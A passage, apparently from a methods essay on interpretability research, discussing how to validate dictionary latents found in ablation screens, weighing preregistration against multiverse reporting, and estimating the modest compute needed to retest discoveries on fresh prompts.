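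For an ablation screen, the practical step is to train a second dictionary and repeat the test for the latents that the researchers want to discuss. A latent that doesn't carry over to the second dictionary still has its measured effect, because subtracting its direction changes the output, but the researchers can no longer claim that it is one of the network's own units. Both of these models process images, so how often this happens in language models is a separate question.

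### Plans made in advance and the freedom to explore

Preregistration limits the analyst's freedom by fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before the results are known. Multiverse reporting leaves that freedom in place but shows the result under every defensible analysis. Mahale used both, and also drafted two abstracts in advance so that neither outcome could be presented as a surprise.

The argument for exempting exploratory work from such rules is that nobody can predict what a screen of thousands of unlabelled latents will find, and a plan may turn out to ask the wrong question. Mahale's preregistered comparison with random circuits gave a result in the wrong direction because it mixed circuits of different sizes, and only a later breakdown by size revealed this. Li's layer check and shuffled control were unplanned too, and are among the most useful parts of the study. One of the study's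 planned comparisons met its target in only one setting, by one pair in 2,560, and missed it in every setting on new images.

These cases support exploring freely, but not reporting the results as tests. Li marks every unplanned analysis, and repeated the layer check on new latents and images after fixing its threshold. Kriegeskorte and colleagues similarly let a researcher explore one part of the data in any way, provided that the other part is used for a single test. That seems the right rule for ablation studies, where new prompts are easy to generate. The plan then has to cover only the confirmatory stage, and a researcher can write it after seeing all the exploratory results. Preregistration is also weaker evidence for a public network than for a clinical trial, because anyone could have run the test before registering it. It is harder to have run the test in advance on new prompts and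 a newly trained dictionary.

A weakness of multiverse reporting is that some analysis choices change what is being estimated. Zero and mean ablation remove different things, so a latent can matter under only one of them without the analysis being unreliable. A useful multiverse keeps the estimand fixed and varies the choices that the claim should hold under, or reports each estimand separately.

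Retesting discoveries need not take much compute. In the running example, a researcher with 44 discoveries could test them on 500 fresh prompts under two replacement values in 44,000 runs, about half a per cent of the original screen. Extra output measures add almost no compute, because the same runs supply them all.
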